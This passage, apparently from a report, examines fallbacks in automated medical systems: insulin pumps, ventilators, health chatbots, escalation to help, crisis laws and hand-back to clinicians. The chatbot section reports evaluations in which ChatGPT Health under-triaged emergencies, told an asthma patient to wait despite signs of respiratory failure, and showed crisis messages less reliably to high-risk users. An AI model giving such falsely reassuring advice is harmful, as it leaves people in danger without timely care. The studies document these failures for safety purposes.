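A rate the algorithm has learned reflects the patient's recent needs, while a preset rate may be months old. But if the sensor was faulty before it failed, the learned rate may be wrong as a result, a risk the preset rate avoids because it doesn't depend on the sensor.

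The final step of the iLet's fallback is the most dangerous, because the system stops delivering insulin. The iLet starts from the user's weight and has no preset rates to return to. A user who can't replace a sensor within three days must switch to injections, and ADCES calls a backup plan "vital".

Omnipod 5 predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead and the t:slim 30 minutes ahead, and when glucose is falling, both reduce or suspend insulin before it gets too low. The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered or supply sugar, so someone may still have to give the patient carbohydrate. ADCES suggests only 5 to 10 grams for a mild low instead of the traditional 15, since the pump will already have cut the insulin.

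A long suspension is a harder problem because the pump cannot distinguish a real low from a false one using the same sensor. If Omnipod 5 has withheld insulin for a prolonged period, it sounds an alarm and gives a fixed basal rate until the user clears the alarm. This protects an unresponsive user from ketoacidosis if the sensor was reading falsely low, but if the reading was right and the user is unconscious, it gives him insulin when he needs sugar. The designer has to choose which mistake to risk. A second, independent glucose measurement would be better than either resuming or withholding insulin by default.

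If the line is blocked, the pump can't push insulin through, and glucose rises whatever rate the algorithm sets. A pressure sensor can detect the blockage, but at a low basal rate the pressure may take hours to build up. Insulin may also leak out under the dressing without raising the pressure. ADCES advises all pump users to check for ketones and replace the tubing if glucose stays high without explanation, for example above 300 mg/dL for more than two hours. Somebody has to do this by hand, so a blocked line should go straight to the top of the escalation ladder.

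The consequences of ignoring an alarm therefore depend on the device. The MiniMed 780G may enter its limited mode after prolonged delivery at the highest or lowest permitted rate, and automation then ends if nobody responds to the request for a blood reading. On the Omnipod 5, prolonged delivery at the maximum rate triggers an alarm and a request to check the sensor, but automation continues.

Tandem, which makes the t:slim pump, presents uninterrupted automation as an advantage. Its *Control-IQ+ Technology* says that the algorithm doesn't drop out because of persistent highs or lows, and that people who take mealtime insulin irregularly spend about four more hours a day in automation with it than with Omnipod 5. More automation helps if the glucose readings are right, but if they are wrong, a rule that interrupts automation after hours at an extreme dose may be the only thing that limits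 the error.

### A sensor that kept sending the wrong number

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could read too low. The company traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. Roughly half had already expired or been used. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* rates the recall as the most serious type. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem.

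None of the table's responses to lost data would have helped, because the sensors kept sending data. Suppose a patient's true glucose is 220 mg/dL but the sensor reports 70. The pump, working as designed, cuts his insulin. His glucose rises further, and the false reading may still be too low to set off a high-glucose alarm.

Four of the five systems that ADCES compared have a model that can use the Libre 3 Plus. But neither Abbott nor the FDA says how many of the injured people were using an automatic pump. Both describe human mistakes, such as skipping insulin or eating too much carbohydrate. The injury count shows that false readings can do serious harm, but it can't provide an injury rate for closed-loop systems.

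Falsely high readings are usually more urgent than falsely low ones, because in a closed loop they make the pump add insulin, which can cause severe low blood sugar within an hour or two. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024) reported an earlier recall of Libre 3 sensors that could read too high. Two people had reported injuries.

A maximum dose limits the harm from a falsely high reading, but a minimum dose would be risky whenever a low reading was genuine. Abbott tells users to check with a blood glucose meter when the sensor doesn't match their symptoms, which works only if they are awake and notice symptoms. On a hospital ward, staff could schedule a blood test before staffing drops for the night. Adding a second sensor of the same model would protect patients less than it seems, because both might come from the same faulty production line.

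### How often insulin systems leave automatic mode

2IQP, the largest trial of automated insulin delivery in type 2 diabetes, randomised 319 adults who used insulin (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, 2025). Two-thirds received a Tandem pump with the Control-IQ+ algorithm, and the rest continued their usual insulin for 13 weeks (Healio, *Automated insulin delivery provides range of glycemic benefits in type 2 diabetes*, 2025).

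The share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 48 to 64 per cent with the automatic pump and from 51 to 52 per cent in the other group. Drug Delivery Business reports one episode of severely low glucose in the pump group, from which the patient recovered after taking carbohydrate by mouth, and no ketoacidosis.

According to Lau and Senior (2025), the patients' pumps were in automatic mode for 93 per cent of the time. The other 7 per cent amounts to about 1 hour 40 minutes a day, or more than six days over the trial. A gap of a few minutes while someone changes a sensor is harmless, but the 7 per cent could also include a whole night without automation every fortnight, which would take up less than half of it. A buyer should therefore ask how long the longest gaps were and what time of day they occurred, as well as the average.

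Other trials support the benefit but provide little evidence about the gaps. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 adults and found that automation added about 22 percentage points to the time in the normal glucose range, or more than five hours a day. Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2026) caution in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery* that studies in type 2 diabetes are few and often small. Healio's *Automated insulin delivery lowers HbA1c, improves time in range* (2025) describes a larger study of Omnipod 5, which 289 of 305 adults completed over 13 weeks, but it had no comparison group.

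One small trial shows why gaps in automation matter. Researchers in Cambridge gave 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis 20 days of fully automatic insulin and 20 days of ordinary treatment. The review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that time in the target glucose range was 53 per cent with automation and 38 per cent without. The only severe episode of low blood sugar in the automatic period happened while the algorithm wasn't running. It still matters to the safety of the system, because the patient was relying on the fallback as well as the algorithm, although it is fair to say that the algorithm caused no severe episodes. A single event can't show that the fallback is more dangerous, but a trial that reported harm separately for each mode could.

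In most of these trials, patients went about their ordinary lives with no clinician watching the pump. They could usually hear an alarm, check their blood and replace the tubing themselves, so the results don't carry over to sedated hospital patients.

### Ventilators and blood pressure, with staff in the room

The ACTiVE trial, published as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), tested automatic ventilation in seven intensive-care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. It randomised 1,514 adults soon after they went onto a ventilator and analysed 1,201. It excluded nearly all the others because the researchers couldn't obtain written consent afterwards.

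For half the patients, a ventilator mode called INTELLiVENT-ASV continuously adjusted breathing support and oxygen. Staff adjusted the ventilator for the rest, following a strict protocol. The main measure was the number of days, out of 28, that a patient was alive and off the ventilator.

| Result | Automatic | Staff following a protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Median days alive and off the ventilator | 16.7 | 16.3 |
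| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Severe low blood oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed a rescue treatment, such as turning face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance, and so could the last two after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they compared. Automation kept patients' ventilation in better ranges, but The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review by intensive-care doctors, notes that only 13 per cent of patients had enough data for that comparison.

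The way the ventilator reduces support is a good model for a fallback. It lowers support in steps to test whether the patient can breathe alone. If the patient's breathing weakens or oxygen level drops, it restores the previous level of support without waiting for anyone. That level was adequate a short time ago, so it is a safer choice than a standard setting.

The trial supports only the claim that automation with intensive-care staff nearby did about as well as very good manual care. The Bottom Line goes further, concluding that the trial "establishes safety" and suggesting that automation might help where staff are scarce. In the trial, clinicians could override the settings at any time and checked at least three times a day whether the patient was ready to come off the ventilator. Patients in the automatic group spent a median of 96 per cent of their hours in the assigned mode, so a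 typical patient spent about an hour a day in another mode, with staff available to manage it.

Hamilton Medical, which makes the ventilator, describes the clinician's role in much the same way, promising in *INTELLiVENT®-ASV®* to turn the user "from a knob-turner into a supervisor". A hospital that uses the ventilator with no supervising clinician present is using an arrangement that ACTiVE didn't test.

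Trials of blood-pressure control have the same limit. *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management Reduces Intraoperative Hypotension* (Joosten et al., 2021) randomised 38 patients having major surgery. In one group, a closed loop adjusted noradrenaline while software advised the anaesthetist on fluids. In the other, staff worked to the same targets by hand. Blood pressure was too low for a median of 1.2 per cent of the operation with the loop and 21.5 per cent without it.

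That large difference makes sense because a machine can correct the dose every few seconds, while an anaesthetist has other work. But each group had only 19 patients, and the rates of minor complications did not clearly differ. An earlier trial by the same team, *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (2020), used separate loops for anaesthesia, fluids and ventilation in patients aged 60 or over. Among its 90 patients, those with automation spent less time too deeply anaesthetised and did slightly better on a cognitive test a week later. In both trials, an anaesthetist was in the room and could take over within seconds.

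### Finding the hazards before the pump runs alone

A University of York programme on autonomous systems has studied an AI-controlled infusion pump for intensive care. Its researchers interviewed 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about the pump's safety. A central idea of the programme is that the AI is one part of a system that also includes staff, other equipment and the way the ward works. A pump that calculates every dose correctly can still be dangerous if it isn't updated when a patient's feed stops.

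Related York work on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, shows how a hazard analysis can change the software itself. The researchers started with a learned model that recommended doses of drugs to raise blood pressure, and worked through these steps:

1. They mapped the clinical work around the model, including who would receive its recommendation and what would happen next.
2. They looked for ways in which the recommendation could lead to harm. One major hazard was a sudden change of dose, which can make the blood pressure swing dangerously.
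3. They turned the hazard into a safety requirement for the model.
4. They changed the model's design to meet the requirement, and tested whether it did.
5. They set out the argument and evidence in a *safety case*, a document that explains why a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A safeguard against one hazard can make another worse. A limit on dose changes prevents a swing caused by a bad recommendation, but it also slows the response to a patient who is bleeding and needs more of the drug at once. A clinician who is present can override the limit. An unattended pump needs an alarm that sounds whenever the limit holds back a dose the algorithm recommends.

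Applied to an insulin infusion on a hospital ward, the method might produce entries like these:

| Hazard | What the equipment can do alone | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| The glucose reading disappears | Move to a lower fixed rate that is safe for a stated time | Test the patient's blood |
| The sensor reads too high | Cap the hourly and total dose | Compare the sensor with a blood test |
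| The feed stops but the insulin continues | Cut the insulin as soon as the feeding pump stops | Restart the feed or give glucose |
| The insulin line blocks | Detect the pressure and sound an alarm | Replace the line |

The last column is the most useful for planning a night shift. Every row has an entry there, so this ward can reduce how often it needs a nurse but can't do without one. The setup in the third row also requires a link between two pumps that may come from different manufacturers. If the hospital can't connect them, its calculations have to allow for the possibility that the feed has stopped.

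### An insulin infusion that loses its reading at 3 a.m.

A hospital patient with type 1 diabetes is receiving liquid feed through a tube and insulin through a vein. At 3 a.m. his glucose sensor fails. The last reading was 150 mg/dL and falling by 20 mg/dL an hour, while the pump was giving 4 units of insulin an hour.

Suppose that each unit per hour lowers his glucose by 10 mg/dL an hour and the feed raises it by 20. (The figures are invented, and real glucose doesn't move in straight lines.) The pump can't tell whether the feed is still running. His glucose at 6 a.m. would then be:

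| Insulin rate after 3 a.m. | Feed still running | Feed stopped at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units an hour, as before | 90 mg/dL | 30 mg/dL |
| 2 units an hour | 150 mg/dL | 90 mg/dL |
| None | 210 mg/dL | 150 mg/dL |

Continuing at the old rate could leave him in a coma, since 30 mg/dL is far below the usual danger line of 70. Stopping the insulin would leave him with almost none for three hours, because insulin given into a vein wears off within minutes. Acid could already be building up by then, even though the glucose numbers in both columns look harmless. Halving the rate is the best of the three options, but it can't continue indefinitely without a blood test.

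A fallback for this patient could run as follows:

1. **3:00 a.m.** The pump holds its rate for 15 minutes, in case the signal returns, and alerts the nurse. Even if the feed has stopped, his glucose falls only to 140 in that time.
2. **3:15 a.m.** The pump drops to 2 units an hour and starts the escalation ladder. The message gives the last reading, the current rate and the time by which somebody must test his blood.
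3. **5:15 a.m.** This is the deadline. His glucose is about 145 if the feed is running and 100 if it isn't. If nobody has come, the pump drops to 1 unit an hour and calls the hospital's emergency team.
4. **8:15 a.m.** If still nobody has come, his glucose is about 175 with the feed or 70 without it. The pump has no safe step left.

The dose reductions give staff five hours to reach him, instead of the two they would have if the pump stayed at 4 units and the feed had stopped. He has also had some insulin throughout.

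The plan depends heavily on how sensitive he is to insulin. If each unit lowers his glucose by 20 mg/dL an hour instead of 10, and the feed stops, he reaches 70 at 4:45 a.m., half an hour before the deadline. The fall of 20 an hour at 3 a.m. wouldn't have shown this, because a richer feed could have been offsetting the insulin's stronger effect. The pump therefore needs to estimate each patient's sensitivity while the sensor is working, and the hospital needs to base the deadline on the highest sensitivity consistent with that estimate.

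That leaves 90 minutes between the call at 3:15 and the point when this patient is in danger. The hospital should require a blood test within an hour. If its night staff have sometimes taken longer than that to answer, it shouldn't run the infusion automatically overnight.

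## When the patient is the only person present

The insulin pump can alert a nurse in the same building. A health chatbot's user is often alone, and the chatbot can't examine her, treat her or let anyone into her home. She may also be a child, or be confused, ashamed or short of breath.

Suppose a 34-year-old woman's asthma has been getting worse since supper. At 1 a.m. she tells a chatbot that her chest is tight and her inhaler isn't helping much, but that it's probably just anxiety. The software has to recognise that she may be in danger, and then somebody has to reach her in time. Researchers have mostly studied whether software recognises the danger, so much less is known about whether help arrives.

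### How well chatbots recognise an emergency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026, and Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published the first independent safety test of it in February. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 scenarios in 21 specialties, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each one was. The team then collected 960 replies by running every scenario under 16 sets of circumstances, which varied the patient's race and gender, added barriers such as having no insurance, or had someone play down the symptoms.

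ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in 52 per cent of the emergencies and too urgent in 65 per cent of the cases that did not need prompt care, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians. It did well on the cases in between and on textbook emergencies such as stroke. In one asthma scenario, it advised the patient to wait even though its explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure.

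The woman's remark about anxiety would probably have made less urgent advice more likely. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the odds of such advice rose 11.7-fold when someone minimised the symptoms. An increase of that size would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 57 per cent. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect.

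The 960 replies came from only 60 scenarios, so the figure of 52 per cent depends on a small number of distinct emergencies. The test also covered the product at only one point in time, and OpenAI can change the product at any time. The asthma reply suggests a fix that doesn't depend on a better model. Ordinary code could check the findings that the model lists and, if they include a sign of respiratory failure, block any advice except to get emergency help. The model should also list those findings before it considers what the patient thinks is wrong with her.

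Real users may do worse than the scenarios suggest, because they leave things out and misread the answers. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 British adults. Three language models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent of cases and named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent. People who consulted the same models chose the right level of care less than 44.2 per cent of the time and named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time. They did no better than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. Newer models have replaced all three, but a developer still has to test the product with ordinary users.

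### Recognising suicide risk

ChatGPT Health is meant to show people at high risk of suicide a message about 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy's team found that the message appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than in those where the person described a specific plan, which clinicians treat as a sign of more immediate danger.

In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025), thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions and never directly answered the very high-risk ones. At the levels in between, the chatbots' willingness to answer didn't follow the clinicians' ratings. The study didn't test whether the chatbots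 could notice over a long conversation that a person is in danger.

A stated suicide plan is a good candidate for a fixed rule that applies regardless of any confidence score. The rule should be based on the meaning of the whole conversation, because a list of forbidden words would block a nurse's question that contained one and miss someone who says goodbye without using any.

### Five ways to get help to someone

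Once the software recognises danger, it has five possible steps, and each of them needs something that the software may not have.

| Step | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Advise her to get help | She can read the advice and believes it | She is too ill to act, or prefers her own explanation |
| Press her to call, with a button that dials | A working phone and a number that is valid where she is | She doesn't press it, or she can't speak |
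| Connect a live line | A staffed service that accepts transfers, and her agreement to talk | She waits in a queue or hangs up |
| Alert a named contact | A contact who has agreed to the role, and her consent | The contact is asleep, far away or the person she fears |
| Call emergency services | Her exact location and a route to the right dispatcher | The crew goes to the wrong address, or police visit someone who didn't need them |

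Location is the hardest of these to supply quickly. A patient in the US who dials 911 normally reaches a dispatcher for her area, but a company that dials 911 from its office reaches a dispatcher for the office's area. Her internet connection may show only which city she is in. The service therefore needs her address and phone number before she becomes too breathless to type them.

A live crisis line doesn't necessarily solve this, because 988 counsellors don't receive the caller's exact address. A counsellor can calm her, stay with her and persuade her to say where she is, but if she hangs up before she does, there may be no way to find her.

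The software also has to interpret a patient's silence. She may have collapsed, or she may have put the phone down to let the ambulance crew in. Home monitors have an advantage because they measure something besides conversation. If an Apple Watch detects a hard fall and then about a minute without movement, it sounds an alarm, counts down, then calls emergency services and gives them the wearer's location. If the wearer is moving, it waits for her to respond.

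Even a monitor with good sensors can overwhelm dispatchers with false alarms. The New York Times' *My Watch Thinks I'm Dead* (2023) described an emergency centre in Summit County, Colorado, that received 185 automatic calls in about a week because skiers' phones and watches misclassified falls and sudden stops as crashes. Handling false alarms leaves dispatchers less time for real emergencies.

For the woman with asthma, a service with staff on duty could work as follows. The timings are illustrative.

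1. Her first message reports an inhaler that isn't working, which triggers a fixed rule. The software tells her in one sentence to call an ambulance and shows a button that dials.
2. If she hasn't pressed it after 30 seconds, the software asks what is stopping her. If she can't speak, she needs emergency text messaging where it exists, or somebody to call for her. If she is worried about the bill, she needs to hear that this can't wait.
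3. Meanwhile, an operator rings her and confirms the address she gave when she signed up.
4. If she neither answers nor types for two minutes, the operator sends an ambulance to that address and rings the neighbour she named.

Steps 3 and 4 require paid staff at 1 a.m. A company without such staff can still offer steps 1 and 2, but it must tell her plainly that nobody is watching the conversation and that no help will come unless she calls. Otherwise she may wait for help instead of calling.

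### What laws and products prescribe

Utah included an early version of such a route in its agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a mental-wellness app for teenage students. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* dates the agreement to 2 December 2024. ElizaChat must have a protocol for passing severe cases to trusted adults. If the app strays into conversations that would require a therapist's licence, the company has 30 days to correct it.

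A trusted adult is a sensible choice for a pupil, who may ignore a hotline number but talk to a school counsellor. But the counsellor goes home at four, and a protocol that depends on school hours doesn't cover nights or holidays. A student in danger needs someone that evening, even if the company has 30 days to fix its software.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, applies to *companion chatbots*, which give humanlike replies and can sustain a relationship with a user. Operators must have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, publish its details and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

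From July 2027, operators must also report how many referrals they issued in the previous year. That number would be a poor measure of safety, because a chatbot with the fault Ramaswamy's team found could issue thousands of referrals to people at low risk and still miss those with a plan. The report would be more useful if it also included how many users reached a counsellor and how often the chatbot gave no referral in high-risk conversations planted as tests.

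The crisis protocol in California's SB 243 covers only suicide and self-harm. It requires nothing when a chatbot tells an adult to sleep off an asthma attack, and users can't be expected to know the difference in legal protection.

In September 2026 the state added a law for children, SB 1119. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which later supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The newspaper reports that the law requires companies to notify parents in certain cases.

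The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives companies more choice than that. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

- It can notify the parent, if the child's account is linked to a parent's and the message wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm. It must also tell the child.
- It can give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar crisis line.

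A company can therefore comply by providing a button without telling a parent, even when it has a linked parent account and no reason to think the parent is dangerous. Once the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable. The law would protect children better if it required both the button and parental notification whenever a linked parent is safe to contact, because a child who won't press the button needs someone else to act.

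California's companion chatbot child safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most duties start on 1 July (National Law Review, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, 2026). Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. SB 243's crisis protocol still applies to users of all ages.

OpenAI already offers adults a way to involve somebody else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published in May, describes how it works:

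1. The user names one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained reviewers read the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives an email, text or app notification saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. It includes no transcript.

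The feature respects adults' choices, and human review should prevent many false alarms. But an hour is a long wait when someone plans to harm themselves that night, and the published steps don't require the contact to confirm that they have taken charge. A text sent at 3 a.m. may go unread until morning. Because only one contact is allowed, the service has nobody else to try, which a hospital would consider inadequate for an on-call rota. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* adds that the feature works only on personal accounts, so people who confide in ChatGPT through an employer's account don't have it.

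The most isolated users may have nobody to name, and for them a staffed line has to take the contact's place.

### Stopping the conversation

Another Californian bill, AB 1988, could suspend a chatbot's conversation with a user in crisis. Under the version in California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), a user who makes a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates a wish to harm oneself or others, first receives a warning and details of the 988 crisis line. A second such expression within 72 hours suspends the conversation until a human moderator has reviewed it. The bill reached the Assembly floor on 21 May 2026, according to CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1988* (2026).

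The reasoning is that suicidal moments often involve acute distress and narrowed thinking, and that a break can reduce the impulse. An earlier draft ended the pause after 20 minutes. The amended one ends it only when the moderator acts, and the board's analysis mentions no deadline for that. If the moderator has gone home, a person who has twice said that she wants to die gets no reply.

The warning also shows a user who values the conversation what not to say, because one more honest sentence will end it. The bill's supporters can answer that a chatbot shouldn't be her confidant in a crisis, and that the pause directs her to people trained to help. That is persuasive if a counsellor is ready to talk to her. The pause would be safer if it began when a human joined the conversation, and the chatbot kept talking with her and repeating the offer of help until then.

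### Privacy and intervention

Most people who mention suicide to a chatbot are not about to attempt it, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in one day, 100 of them are in imminent danger, and the software detects 90 of those. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 1 alert in 12 is real.

If the company sent police to every alert, it would send them to 1,000 people who didn't need them. Suppose instead that human reviewers check every alert first, and pass on 90 per cent of the real cases and 5 per cent of the false alarms. Police would then visit 81 people who needed them and 50 who didn't. Nine people whom the software had correctly flagged would get no visit, and strangers would have read the private conversations of about 1,090 people.

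CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objects to this kind of review in AB 1988. It warns that human review and reporting could create privacy risks for people who discuss sensitive subjects, and that the definition of a crisis expression could include speech that isn't about a crisis. Its members would pay for the reviewers, which is a reason to check its claims, but the arithmetic supports its concern about false alarms. That concern doesn't justify dropping the review while keeping the intervention. Fewer strangers would read the conversations, but the police would visit far more people.

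After an unwanted visit, a person may lose a job or custody of a child, or be hospitalized against her will. Police often answer such calls in the United States, and about a fifth of the people in The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings were recorded as showing signs of mental illness. The risk of being killed during a single visit is much lower, but the figure explains why some people would rather tell nobody.

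In *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) surveyed 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent said they feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation. Chatbots attract people partly because they seem free of such consequences. *AB 1988* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) quotes research in which users valued a companion that was always available and didn't judge them.

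Intervening could lose its benefit if it leads people to stop telling the chatbot how they feel. In the example, intervening reaches 81 of the 100 people in danger. Suppose that the chatbot instead only offers a crisis line, without calling anyone, and half of the 90 people it detects accept. That policy reaches 45 people. Intervening then reaches more people unless over 44 per cent of those in danger stop telling the chatbot how they feel. Nobody seems to have measured that share for chatbots, though both sides of the argument depend on it.

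The argument for intervening anyway is that death is permanent, while most people can recover from an embarrassing visit. A suicidal crisis may also pass within hours, so a person who resents the call at first may later be glad of it. The argument against it is that the company knows little about her, can't follow up and may make her less willing to accept help from anyone.

A graded response accounts for both. The software can offer a live counsellor to everyone who mentions suicide, since an unnecessary offer does little harm. It can also alert a contact the user has chosen. A human reviewer should call emergency services only after reviewing the case, finding a specific and immediate threat, and trying to speak to the user. Where a mental-health crew is available, the reviewer should ask for it instead of the police. The service should explain all this at sign-up, while the user is still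 well enough to decide.

Prior consent is a weaker guide for a child, because a twelve-year-old can't weigh the risks and a parent may be the cause of the distress. The child needs a second adult, such as a school nurse, whom the software can alert if contacting the parent isn't safe.

### Where there is no clinician to call

Every step so far requires an ambulance, a hotline or a doctor somewhere. Brown and Yamoah describe places that may have none of these. In Ghana, mobile networks and health platforms run chatbots that collect symptoms and tell people whether to seek care. Some users get their first and main advice this way, and the screen may not make clear that a computer produced it or how certain the advice is.

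In Zambia, researchers found that software could detect diabetic eye disease acceptably and, in a study at three health facilities, read chest X-rays as well as radiologists. Brown and Yamoah point out that neither the studies nor the later deployment documents addressed whether patients knew a program was assessing them or could ask a human to check.

One proposal is that no diagnostic agent should produce a final result that nobody can review. Before buying an agent, a hospital or ministry would check whether a patient or clinician can stop its output from taking effect until a human has reviewed it. The proposal leaves open whether this override is feasible in a clinic with few resources, which is its main difficulty.

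Some safeguards are feasible even in a clinic with no clinician present, since the override doesn't have to be immediate. Patients can learn from a health worker or a poster, in their own language, that a program reads their X-rays. The clinic can store each film for a radiologist elsewhere to read within the week, and offer a laboratory test for tuberculosis to any patient with a persistent cough, whatever the software found. These measures don't help a patient who is bleeding now, so a service that handles emergencies also needs transport and somewhere to send her.

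People who defend these programs often argue that imperfect software is better than no care. In a district without a radiologist, refusing to use it can leave tuberculosis untreated, and patients may infect their families and die. But no care is usually the wrong comparison, because people without a doctor still travel to a hospital, consult a drug seller or go back when they get worse. False reassurance from a program can stop them from doing so.

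Suppose 50 people in a district have tuberculosis, and 20 of them would eventually get treatment without screening. A screening program flags 45 of the 50. The five it misses believe they are well and stop seeking care.

| Arrangement | People treated, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| No screening | 20 |
| Screening, with transport and testing that get 80% of flagged people to treatment | 36 |
| Screening alone, after which 40% of flagged people reach treatment, as before | 18 |

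The software is equally accurate in the last two rows. Combined with transport and testing, it nearly doubles the number of people treated. When it is used alone, two fewer people are treated than with no screening, and some healthy people make a long journey for a test.

"Better than no care" is a reasonable minimum only if somebody has measured what patients do now and counted the people harmed by false reassurance. It shouldn't be the goal, because a government that accepts it has little reason to hire radiologists. It also doesn't justify hiding from a patient that a program read her X-ray, since telling her doesn't require a doctor. A ministry could use the purchase contract to require a local comparison in the first year, funded laboratory testing for everyone the program flags, and a date when the permission expires unless results have improved.

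## Handing the case back to a clinician

In most services, a clinician eventually returns. Suppose the physician on call wakes at 7:10 on Sunday morning, finds several missed calls about a man's apixaban, and accepts the case. She has never met him, and the software has been handling his case for seven and a half hours. The *hand-back* is the return of the case, and of authority over it, from the system to a clinician. It has to quickly bring her up to date on what happened in those hours.

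### What she needs to know first

A log of the night would start at 11:40 p.m. and reach the urgent part last. The man usually takes his morning tablet at 8 a.m., so the physician has 50 minutes to decide whether he should take it. A better order is:

1. **What needs deciding, and by when.** She may have only a minute before another call, and the deadline tells her whether the rest can wait.
2. **What is still running.** A pump, a timer or a scheduled message can change the patient's situation while she reads.
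3. **What the system didn't know.** A gap in the information is often the reason the case came to her, so she should start her own enquiries there.
4. **What the system did.** She needs this to avoid repeating or contradicting it, but most of it won't change in the next few minutes.

The first item should also include any treatment the system has already given that limits the clinician's choices, such as a dose of insulin.

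No trial seems to have tested this order for software. The closest evidence comes from handovers between doctors. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on I-PASS, a handover method that starts with how ill the patient is and ends with the receiving doctor repeating the plan in her own words. After nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada introduced it, medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent, across 10,740 admissions. The hospitals also trained their staff, so the improvement can't be attributed to the order alone. Software could copy the last step by making the physician enter the dose herself instead of pressing "Approve".

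Physicians may ask for a handover in the order of a standard clinical note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked ten outpatient physicians what they needed when taking over a patient. All ten preferred the SOAP note, which gives the patient's account, then measurements, then the likely diagnosis, then the plan. They also wanted to read the full conversation and edit the note. SOAP follows the way doctors learn to reason, but because it puts the plan last, a designer can put the deadline for an overnight case above the note.

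### A hand-back note for one overnight case

This note is invented. It gives the physician the apixaban case as it stands at 7:10 a.m.

> Two questions need your decision now. **Should he take his last tablet, which is 5 mg?** He usually takes it at 8 a.m. but can take it as late as 2 p.m. **What dose should he have from tonight?** The pharmacy needs a prescription by 4 p.m. An automatic reminder will tell him at 8 a.m. to take his tablet. A referral to the pharmacist, due at 9 a.m., is on hold until you send or cancel it. It is not known why his doctor halved the dose in March, which strength he has taken since then, or what his weight and kidney function are. He is 81, so either a low weight or a poor kidney result would support the lower dose. The software issued no prescription. It called you at 11:40 p.m., your deputy at 12:10 a.m. and the call centre at 12:40 a.m., then tried all three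 again, but nobody accepted the case. It told him which symptoms need an ambulance. At 11:35 p.m. he reported no bleeding, new medicines or planned operations. His telephone number and the full conversation are attached.

The reminder is easy to overlook because it comes from a different part of the service, but it could lead him to take the tablet before she has decided. The note also records that the answers are his and when he gave them, because "no bleeding" on its own would suggest that somebody had checked that morning.

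The note recommends no dose because the software has no basis for choosing one. Prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey disagreed about whether a system should show its suggestions when it is uncertain. The physician's next step is to call the patient and ask him to read out the labels on his bottles.

### Why people take over badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the parts the designers couldn't automate. The operator therefore gets less practice, yet has to step in when something unusual happens.

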